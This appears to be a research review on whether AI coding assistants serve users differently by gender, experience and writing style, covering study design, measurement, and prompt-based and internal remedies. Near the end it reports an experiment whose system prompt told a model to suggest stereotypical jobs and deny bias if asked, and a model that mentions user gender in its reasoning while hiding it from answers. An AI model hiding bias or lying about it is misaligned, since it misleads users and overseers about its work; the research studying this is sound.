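Researchers can't assign people a gender at random, but they can choose what the model is told about a user. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), which tested advice rather than code, attached eight different identities to each request and kept everything else the same, so any consistent difference in the answers was caused by the description. But the description in such a test may be nothing like what an assistant normally receives. Gupta and colleagues, for example, chose their wording because it had the strongest effect.

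Some researchers have a language model play the user throughout a conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong, which can change how often the assistant succeeds. They also often rated the assistant more favourably.

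Studies of unequal treatment that use simulated users have a further problem if the simulation imitates some groups better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Simulation worked worst as a substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing which model simulated the customer also changed the assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points. A gap between two simulated groups could therefore come from the simulation rather than the assistant.

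Studying real users avoids these problems, but real users differ in experience, wording, patience and many other ways. Entezami and Endres used both methods separately, so they couldn't tell whether any of their 20 real users would have received a different website under another name.

### Replaying real requests

In OpenAI's study of user names, Eloundou and colleagues combined the two approaches by having a model answer real requests again under different names. They had to allow for chance when comparing the answers. Suppose a model answers the ambiguous "ECE" request with teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of random pairs, Mary would get teaching and John engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the answers would be reversed. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, so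 a model whose answers didn't depend on the name would score zero. The same calculation works for code, by subtracting the number of problems solved only for one user from the number solved only for the other.

They replayed only first messages because a different answer might have led the user to write something else next. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses longer transcripts that end with a message from the user. Researchers could keep such a conversation fixed up to that point, change the user's identity and compare the next answers, but they wouldn't know how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

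Editing a request also takes care, because some personal details matter to the task. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) removes signs of the user's identity and status but keeps every fact relevant to the request. For example, if a teacher asks for a game for seven-year-olds, the children's age has to stay.

Public collections of chats are a poor source for a new study of coding. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), WildChat's more than a million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. People now give agents much larger tasks. Janzen and colleagues also found, in the conversations they collected, that real requests are often too vague to test.

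A better test would be to give women and men the same programming tasks, save the requests they write, and send each request to the assistant three times, labelled as coming from a woman, labelled as coming from a man, and with no gender stated. Comparing the responses to the same request under different labels would show the effect of stated gender. Comparing the responses to women's and men's requests under the same label would show the effect of what they wrote, including any details they left out.

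### Chance, measures and judges

Researchers need to run every version of a prompt several times, including the neutral baseline that all the others share. Kondrup and colleagues, for example, averaged their results over five runs. Researchers can also compare two sets of neutral runs. If those two sets differ as much as the neutral and labelled runs do, the label probably had no effect.

Studies should also count both the answers that become wrong and the answers that become correct. Kondrup and colleagues report how often a correct answer became wrong after they added details about the user, but this number can be above zero even if the details have no effect. When Gupta and colleagues described the user as a senior Spanish man, Gemini failed 8% of the problems it had solved without a description, but it solved almost as many that it had previously failed. Kondrup and colleagues also report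 a "flip rate", which counts changes in either direction. It measures how unstable the answers are, but not whether the user is better or worse off.

The main outcome should clearly matter to the user. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a test of advice on quitting smoking, five of six models gave experts fewer facts than novices. This could be worse service or a sensible way to avoid repeating what an expert knows. A shorter code explanation is just as ambiguous, but a program that fails its tests is clearly worse for the user. Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see the results and count missing programs as failures.

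The choice of problems can also affect the result. Gemini's answers averaged 1.61 signs of the user's identity on easy problems and 1.27 on hard ones. Gupta and colleagues warn that studies using only difficult problems may underestimate how much a model adapts to its users. But very easy problems are unsuitable for measuring pass rates, because almost every program works. A study needs a range of difficulty, including enough problems that the model solves only some of the time.

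Researchers often use another language model to judge explanations and designs, which tests can't assess. Eloundou and colleagues found that when they told the judge which answer had gone to which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did the same when they swapped the groups. They fixed much of this problem by hiding the groups and asking the judge which answer a stereotype would assign to each group. They also showed each pair of answers in both orders.

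The revised judge agreed well with people about gender stereotypes but less well about racial ones, so a judge that works for one group may need a separate check for another. Counting several models' reviews of one program as separate evidence, as in the study of AI reviewers, doesn't solve this, because the models may make the same mistakes.

### Older models and longer sessions

Most of the models in these experiments are one to three years old. GPT-4.1, which built half of Entezami and Endres' websites, dates from April 2025, and Gupta and colleagues' two models are from the same year. Janzen and colleagues' AI reviewers included a March 2024 version of Claude 3 Haiku and the even older GPT-3.5 Turbo. By mid-2026, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) included GPT-4o only as an example of an earlier generation, alongside newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6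 Sol.

We can't assume that the differences have disappeared. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (October 2026), smoking advice from all six models still varied with how the user was described. But newer models solve many of the old test problems almost every time, so pass rates on those problems can't differ much between users. Repeating the old experiments on these models could show little or no difference simply because the tasks have become too easy.

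Most of the controlled tests also evaluate a single answer, while an agent may work for an hour, run its own tests and respond to corrections. That extra work could shrink a small difference between users. Suppose a first attempt works 66% of the time for one user and 64% for another. If the agent can detect failures and try up to three times, with the same chance of success on each attempt, the success rates rise to about 96% and 95%.

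Longer sessions can also create a gap that a single-answer test would miss, even if the model treats experienced users and beginners identically. Suppose the first answer works 66% of the time for everyone, and anyone who notices a failure gets one more attempt with the same chance of success. If experienced users notice 90% of failures and beginners notice half, then 86% of experienced users and 77% of beginners end up with a working program.

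A long session can also reveal more about the user. Kondrup and colleagues point out that models can infer personal details during a conversation and carry them into later answers. An early inference that someone is a beginner might affect many small decisions, even if its effect on any one answer is too small to detect.

### A study that could settle the question

The study below would begin with real people using a current agent and then replay their first requests. Its numbers are estimates that a pilot would have to check, particularly the share of outcomes that change by chance.

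| Part of the study | Plan |
|---|---|
| Participants | 400 women, 400 men and at least 100 non-binary people, with a similar spread of programming test scores in each group |
| Tasks | 40 small projects with hidden tests, chosen so that the agent completes about two thirds |
| Live sessions | One task per person, lasting up to an hour; a random half use an agent that receives their real profile, and the others use one that doesn't |
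| Replay | Each of the 900 first requests, with personal details removed, sent four times in each of seven versions: no description, an irrelevant detail, woman, man, non-binary, junior and senior |
| Models | Three current models from different companies, including one that other researchers can download |
| Main outcome | Whether the program passes every hidden test |
| Other outcomes | Time, number of prompts, security flaws, and how long another programmer takes to change the code |
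| Judging | Tests where possible; otherwise people and models who don't know who made the request |
| Analysis | A plan published in advance, with three main comparisons in the replay: woman and man, non-binary and man, junior and senior |

The live sessions could detect a ten-point gap between women and men, or show that any gap was smaller than that. They would estimate non-binary participants' pass rate to within about nine points. The replay would give 3,600 pairs of answers for each comparison, enough to detect a two-point difference after correction if about 11% of outcomes changed. It would take 25,200 runs per model. Gupta and colleagues collected 20,045 answers from Gemini, but agent runs cost more than single answers. Paying 900 participants the $30 that Basha and colleagues offered would cost $27,000, and recruiting that many people would probably be harder than paying them.

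The replay would show whether a difference came from the stated identity or from the requests. If the replayed requests worked equally well but the live sessions ended differently, researchers could look at how people checked and corrected the agent's work. They could also send the saved requests to each new model without recruiting anyone again.

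## Do instructions in the prompt remove the differences?

Instructions sometimes reduce the differences between users, but they don't reliably remove them. The evidence is indirect, because nobody appears to have published a test of whether such instructions make a coding assistant treat people more equally across gender, experience or writing style. In a related experiment with quiz questions, removing personal details from the prompt worked better than telling the model to ignore them. When models wrote code that made unfair decisions about other people, testing the code and telling the model exactly what was wrong worked best.

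### Four remedies for one request

A user might write, "Hi, I'm Sarah and I'm new to Python. Could you maybe write a function that sorts our invoices by date? I think the ones without a date should go last." If the tool's maker worries that the name, the inexperience or the hedging could lead to worse code, it can try four things.

| Remedy | What happens to Sarah's request |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore her traits | It stays the same, but the tool adds "Don't let the user's name, gender or experience affect the code" |
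| Remove the traits | "Could you maybe write a function that sorts our invoices by date? I think the ones without a date should go last." |
| Rewrite it in a standard style | "I'm Sarah and I'm new to Python. Write a function that sorts invoices by date. Put invoices without a date last." |
| Check the output | It stays the same, but the tool tests the function and sends any failure back to the model |

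The first two deal with what Sarah says about herself and leave "could you maybe" in place. Rewriting does the reverse. A check doesn't address the cause at all, but it can catch a bad result whatever the cause was. For example, the model might write this:

```python
def sort_invoices(invoices):
    return sorted(invoices, key=lambda invoice: invoice["date"])
```

The function works unless an invoice has no date, in which case the program crashes because Python can't compare a missing value with a date. A test with one undated invoice would reveal the problem, and the model could fix it without anyone knowing whether Sarah's name contributed to it. But the same test would not detect a condescending explanation.

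Removing the traits has a cost here too, because it hides a good reason to explain the code more fully.

### Ignoring personal details or removing them

The closest test of the first two remedies used factual questions and safety prompts. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told three open models that the user had one of 18 identities, such as being a woman, a teenager, unemployed or a PhD holder. They measured how far the score for each identity was from the average for all 18, so a result close to zero would mean that a model served them all about equally well.

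They then tried two remedies. One was an instruction not to assume or use the user's identity. The other was a system that finds personal details in a request, asks a model whether each one matters to the answer, and removes those that don't. These are the averages for the three models, in points:

| Test | No remedy | Instruction | Details removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
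| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The instruction's apparent success on general knowledge came almost entirely from one model, gpt-oss-20B, whose result fell from 4.48 to 0.61. The average for the other two hardly changed. Across the 12 combinations of model and test, the instruction reduced the differences in seven and increased them in five, while removing the details reduced them in all 12.

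Even then, some differences remained. Without the identity, all 18 users' requests were nearly the same, so the remaining differences are probably mostly due to chance or imperfect editing. Some of the original differences were probably due to chance as well.

After answering the neutral request, the system can optionally adapt the presentation to the user, then check that the content hasn't changed. This would suit Sarah, because a coding assistant could write the sorting function without knowing she was a beginner and add a beginner's explanation afterwards.

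Zhang and colleagues didn't test code. They took their measure from Vijjini and colleagues (2025), whose study is probably the closest to a direct test because it included programming tasks and discussed defensive prompts. But Vijjini and colleagues studied stated identity across many kinds of task, not how well coding assistants work for programmers with different experience or writing styles.

Removing a label may also leave related information behind. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined how language models explain automated predictions about people. Withholding protected traits removed some differences between groups, but not errors that arose from other facts about those people, and less accurate models sometimes made new errors. Similarly, a coding tool could delete the word "junior" while the user's code still looked like a beginner's.

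### Can a warning counteract loaded wording?

A user can also sway a model with wording that has nothing to do with identity. In *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026) used 2,368 pairs of two-option software dilemmas. The two versions in each pair had the same logic and the same correct answer, but one included a biasing phrase, such as one that described keeping passwords in plain text as "so much easier to manage, right?" The eight kinds of bias included following the crowd and being swayed by a known outcome.

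The researchers counted how often a model chose a different option when the phrase was present. They ran six inexpensive models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families five times on each version.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Choices that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
| Explain why the decision might be biased | 13.3% |
| Don't let cognitive bias influence the reasoning | 10.3% |
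| Act as an unbiased software engineer | 10.2% |
| Both of the previous two | 8.3% |
| Describe the relevant good practice, then use it to decide | 7.2% |
| Describe good practice and avoid cognitive bias | 6.3% |

Telling the model to be unbiased helped a little. The two warnings together had a statistically significant effect overall, but not for any single model or kind of bias after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking the model to describe good practice first worked better, cutting the changes by about half. For Sarah's function, the model might first note that missing dates need an explicit rule and a test. This gives the model a specific task, whereas "be unbiased" leaves it to work out what the bias is.

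The method failed when the biased version revealed the outcome. The models then tended to change their choices at least as often as they did without the method, perhaps because they picked good practices that justified the outcome they already knew.

The instruction was also less effective outside the multiple-choice format. Sovrano and colleagues asked two models for open-ended advice on 40 dilemmas where the instruction had previously stopped the phrase from changing a model's choice. With the instruction, the recommendation still changed in 11 of 40 dilemmas for GPT-4o mini and 12 of 40 for a small Llama model, compared with 16 of 40 for both without it. The samples were too small to rule out chance.

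These phrases are uncommon. The researchers confirmed them in 97 of 5,269 coding prompts (1.8%) from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT, though they may have missed some. If the models changed their choice for 12.9% of those prompts, that would affect about one coding prompt in 400.

The experiment also doesn't compare groups of users. Its most common real-world cue is a closing "right?". Some linguists associate such tag questions with women's speech, but in these dilemmas "right?" pushes the model towards a particular answer, while Sarah's "could you maybe" doesn't.

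### Removing bias from code that judges people

Researchers have tested more remedies on third-party bias, which is easier to detect than user-side bias because the unfair rule is in the code:

```python
def can_borrow(income, gender):
    if gender == "male":
        return income > 30000
    return income > 40000
```

A test can run this function for a man and a woman who both earn 35,000. Only the man can borrow, so the code is biased.

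In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of test. They gave five models 334 tasks about income, employment and health insurance. The prompts listed facts the program could use, including gender, age and race. A function counted as biased if changing one protected trait, and nothing else, changed its result for anyone.

The researchers then asked the models to avoid bias, with or without examples and step-by-step reasoning. In a second version, they also gave the models a report of the tests that had failed. This is the share of biased functions for three of the models:

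| Remedy | GPT-4, any trait | GPT-4, gender | GPT-4 Turbo, gender | PaLM 2, any trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 38.6% | 33.5% | 18.0% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 36.2% | 16.5% | 1.8% | 31.1% |
| Instruction with two examples | 68.6% | 24.3% | 0.3% | 33.8% |
| Instruction to identify and avoid traits that may cause bias | 32.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 33.5% |
| The previous instruction plus test results | 4.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

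Huang and colleagues conclude that direct prompting has limited effectiveness. That fits their overall results, but some of the gender results are much better. A simple instruction nearly eliminated gender bias in GPT-4 Turbo's code, and a more detailed one did the same for GPT-4, where most of the remaining bias concerned age, region and education. With PaLM 2, an older Google model, every version of the instruction made the overall result worse.

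The models often couldn't find the bias themselves, so it helped to give them test results that named the trait and the failing case. When the researchers showed GPT-3.5 its own biased code, it recognised only 19% of the age bias and 39% of the gender bias.

The fall from 59.9% to 4.8% probably overstates how well this would work elsewhere, because the same tests supplied the feedback and measured the improvement. A model can't get feedback on a rule that the tests miss. At first, for instance, the tests included nobody over 65, so they couldn't detect a rule that treated older people differently. Fixing the bias could also change what the program did. Of ten functions checked before and after the repair, three no longer did the same job.

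The definition of bias is also strict. It counts any effect of education as bias, even though some jobs require a qualification. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating how much generated code is unfair.

### Newer tests and a better specification

More recent results are mixed. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on 343 tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit or suits a job. One prompt told the models to think step by step and consider the condition "carefully to ensure fairness". Another added that the model was a fair and impartial developer.

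| Biased programs | No instruction | Step by step, with fairness | Same, as a fair developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6% | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| Google's codechat-bison | 40.1% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Code Llama 70B | 28.3% | 25.7% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% | unclear | 48.8% |

The paper gives the missing figure as 36.65%, but the whole row of results is identical to a row in another table for Claude without any instruction, so the row is probably a copying error.

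Step-by-step reasoning also made things worse in the software dilemmas and for GPT-3.5 in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Rabbi and colleagues think reasoning brings out stereotypes the model has already learned. Current models usually reason before they answer and do it far better than GPT-3.5, so it isn't clear that the same would happen now.

The researchers also divided the work among several copies of GPT-3.5, with roles such as requirements engineer, developer and tester. This reduced the share of biased programs to 24.5%. When they told every role to consider fairness, the share rose to 31.1%. They suggest this happened because no single role took responsibility, but the increase may be due to chance. With roughly 290 working programs in each group, a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.08.

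A more specific approach worked better. Before any code existed, one copy of the model sorted the available facts into those the task required and those the program mustn't use. Other copies then checked the code against that list and repaired it. Three rounds of repair lowered the share of biased programs from 48.4% to 16.9%, without using any test results. The code also made better use of the relevant facts. Employment status was the exception. It still caused bias in 16.6% of programs, perhaps because the reviewer, like the developer, accepted the link between employment and income. *Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported reductions of up to 90% from giving models the results of bias tests.

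Removing a request to use sex from the prompt can reduce bias, but doesn't always eliminate it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) asked ChatGPT for functions that assess credit risk. When the prompt required every listed fact, including sex, 62% of the functions were biased by sex. When the model could choose which facts to use, 21% were. The researchers also tried examples, step-by-step reasoning and a team of models that reviewed the code, but bias was still common afterwards.

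Models have also become better at spotting this kind of bias. In Basha and colleagues' study of biased code, Gemini found 95.7% of the biased examples, and 84% of the examples it flagged were biased. A review like this could catch the lending function above, but it wouldn't help Sarah, because her faulty function contains nothing about gender or experience.

### Why writing style is hard to neutralise

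An instruction to ignore gender doesn't tell the model what to do with a hedge, and removing a name leaves the hedge in place.

Van Koevering and Field tried to intervene inside a model instead of through its prompt. They had trained a classifier to tell the women's and men's styles apart, which in effect gave them a direction in the small Llama model's internal activity that separates the two. In a steering test, they pushed the activity along that direction while the model was writing.

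Steering the model towards the women's style produced more hedging and uncertainty, so the direction does affect how the model writes. But the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths. The researchers conclude that the model's representation of style is entangled with features it needs for writing in general. The test didn't show that steering could give both groups equally good answers. Steering would be even riskier with code, where one wrong character can stop a program from running.

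In another test, the researchers replaced the model's activity on one style of request with its activity on the other, one layer at a time. Swapping the early layers changed the output most, but the effect was only about 15% smaller by layer 22 of 28. That makes it hard to find one place where a developer could remove the influence of style.

Rewriting the request avoids these technical problems. Van Koevering and Field object that it requires users to spend extra tokens, "effectively putting a price on women-associated linguistic ...". They also consider it unfair to ask people to write more directly, because their writing habits are largely unconscious and a blunter style may feel unnatural or unprofessional.

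The objection about cost is strongest if each user has to notice the problem and pay for the fix. If the tool rewrote everyone's requests and its maker paid, the cost would be spread evenly, and it would be tiny for a short request. Rewriting could still change the meaning. Sarah's "I think the ones without a date should go last" could be a polite instruction, or she might be unsure. The rewritten version turns it into a definite instruction, whereas a good assistant might ask her.

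Other evidence suggests that style is hard to change with instructions. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two kinds of prompt on two models that explained decisions about people from different groups. Differences in the style of the explanations persisted in both models. The paper hypothesizes that these differences come from training.

### How a guardrail can hide or add bias

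A guardrail may stop a model from mentioning a trait without stopping the trait from affecting the work. When Gupta and colleagues described the user to GPT-OSS, the model mentioned the user's gender far more often in its reasoning than in its answers. A tool maker who checked only the answers would see almost no sign of gender, with or without a guardrail. It is better to check whether the finished programs work equally well for different users.

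An instruction can also introduce a trait that the user never mentioned. If Sarah had left out her name, the instruction "ignore the fact that the user may be a woman" would have put gender into a request about invoices. Huang and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their experiment, where the longer prompts may have confused the models by naming the sensitive traits more often.

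A tool's maker can also deliberately write bias into the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. For an experiment on student writing, *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) used one system prompt that instructed the model not to suggest stereotypical jobs and another that instructed it to suggest them and to deny being biased if asked. Users normally can't see system prompts. The maker of a coding tool could introduce bias less deliberately, for example by instructing the model to keep code simple for anyone who seems inexperienced.

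### When an instruction is still worth adding

Despite these problems, there is a good case for trying an instruction, because it costs almost nothing, takes minutes to add and is often the only change available to a company that builds on someone else's model. For this reason, *Sima AIunty* (2026) tested a guardrail in an audit of how models rate potential marriage partners from different Indian castes. Instructing two models to ignore caste and other signs of status narrowed the gaps in ratings between castes in several cases but didn't consistently close them.

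Some of the coding results are much stronger, particularly those for GPT-4 Turbo on gender. OpenAI's hidden note telling ChatGPT that a user's profile is usually irrelevant may also have helped. Newer models generally follow instructions better than those in most of these experiments, so a guardrail might work better now. This is worth testing on current models, but it isn't evidence that the differences have gone.

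The results suggest that specific instructions about what to do work better than general appeals to fairness. For Sarah, a tool's prompt could include, "Write the same program you would write for anyone with these requirements. Use the person's experience only to decide how much to explain." This still allows the model to adapt its explanations to her experience, which is useful, and someone can check whether it followed the instruction.

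Testing whether a guardrail removes Gemini's one-point gap between junior and senior users would take a large experiment. Researchers would need to measure the gap with and without the guardrail. Because both measurements are uncertain, comparing them takes about twice as many problems as detecting the gap, or roughly 17,000 with each version of the prompt. A trial on 50 requests could show that an instruction breaks the code or makes the answers patronising, but not that the model now treats everyone equally.

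### Teaching tools that withhold solutions

Teachers use guardrails for a different purpose. CodeHelp, which Mark Liffiton and colleagues introduced for programming classes in 2023, prompts a language model to help students without writing the solution for them. If Sarah asked why her function crashed, such a tool might explain that Python can't compare a missing value with a date and suggest handling undated invoices separately, but it would leave the code to her.

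This restriction applies to every student but may not affect them equally. An experienced student can turn the hint into a line of Python in a minute, while a beginner may not know where to start. The experiment by Zi and colleagues suggests that replacing code with prose could also be harder for students who know less English.

The restriction could just as well help beginners most, since they have the most to learn from writing the code and are most likely to accept a solution they don't understand. CodeHelp can also ask for more information when a question is too vague, which addresses the missing details that cause many of beginners' failures.

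No published study seems to compare how tools like CodeHelp affect students of different genders, experience levels or fluency in English. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* comes closest, but that study taught students how to ask for help instead of restricting the model's answers. To test the restriction, a course could randomly assign students to receive either hints or full solutions, then compare how well beginners and more experienced students in each group program without help at the end.
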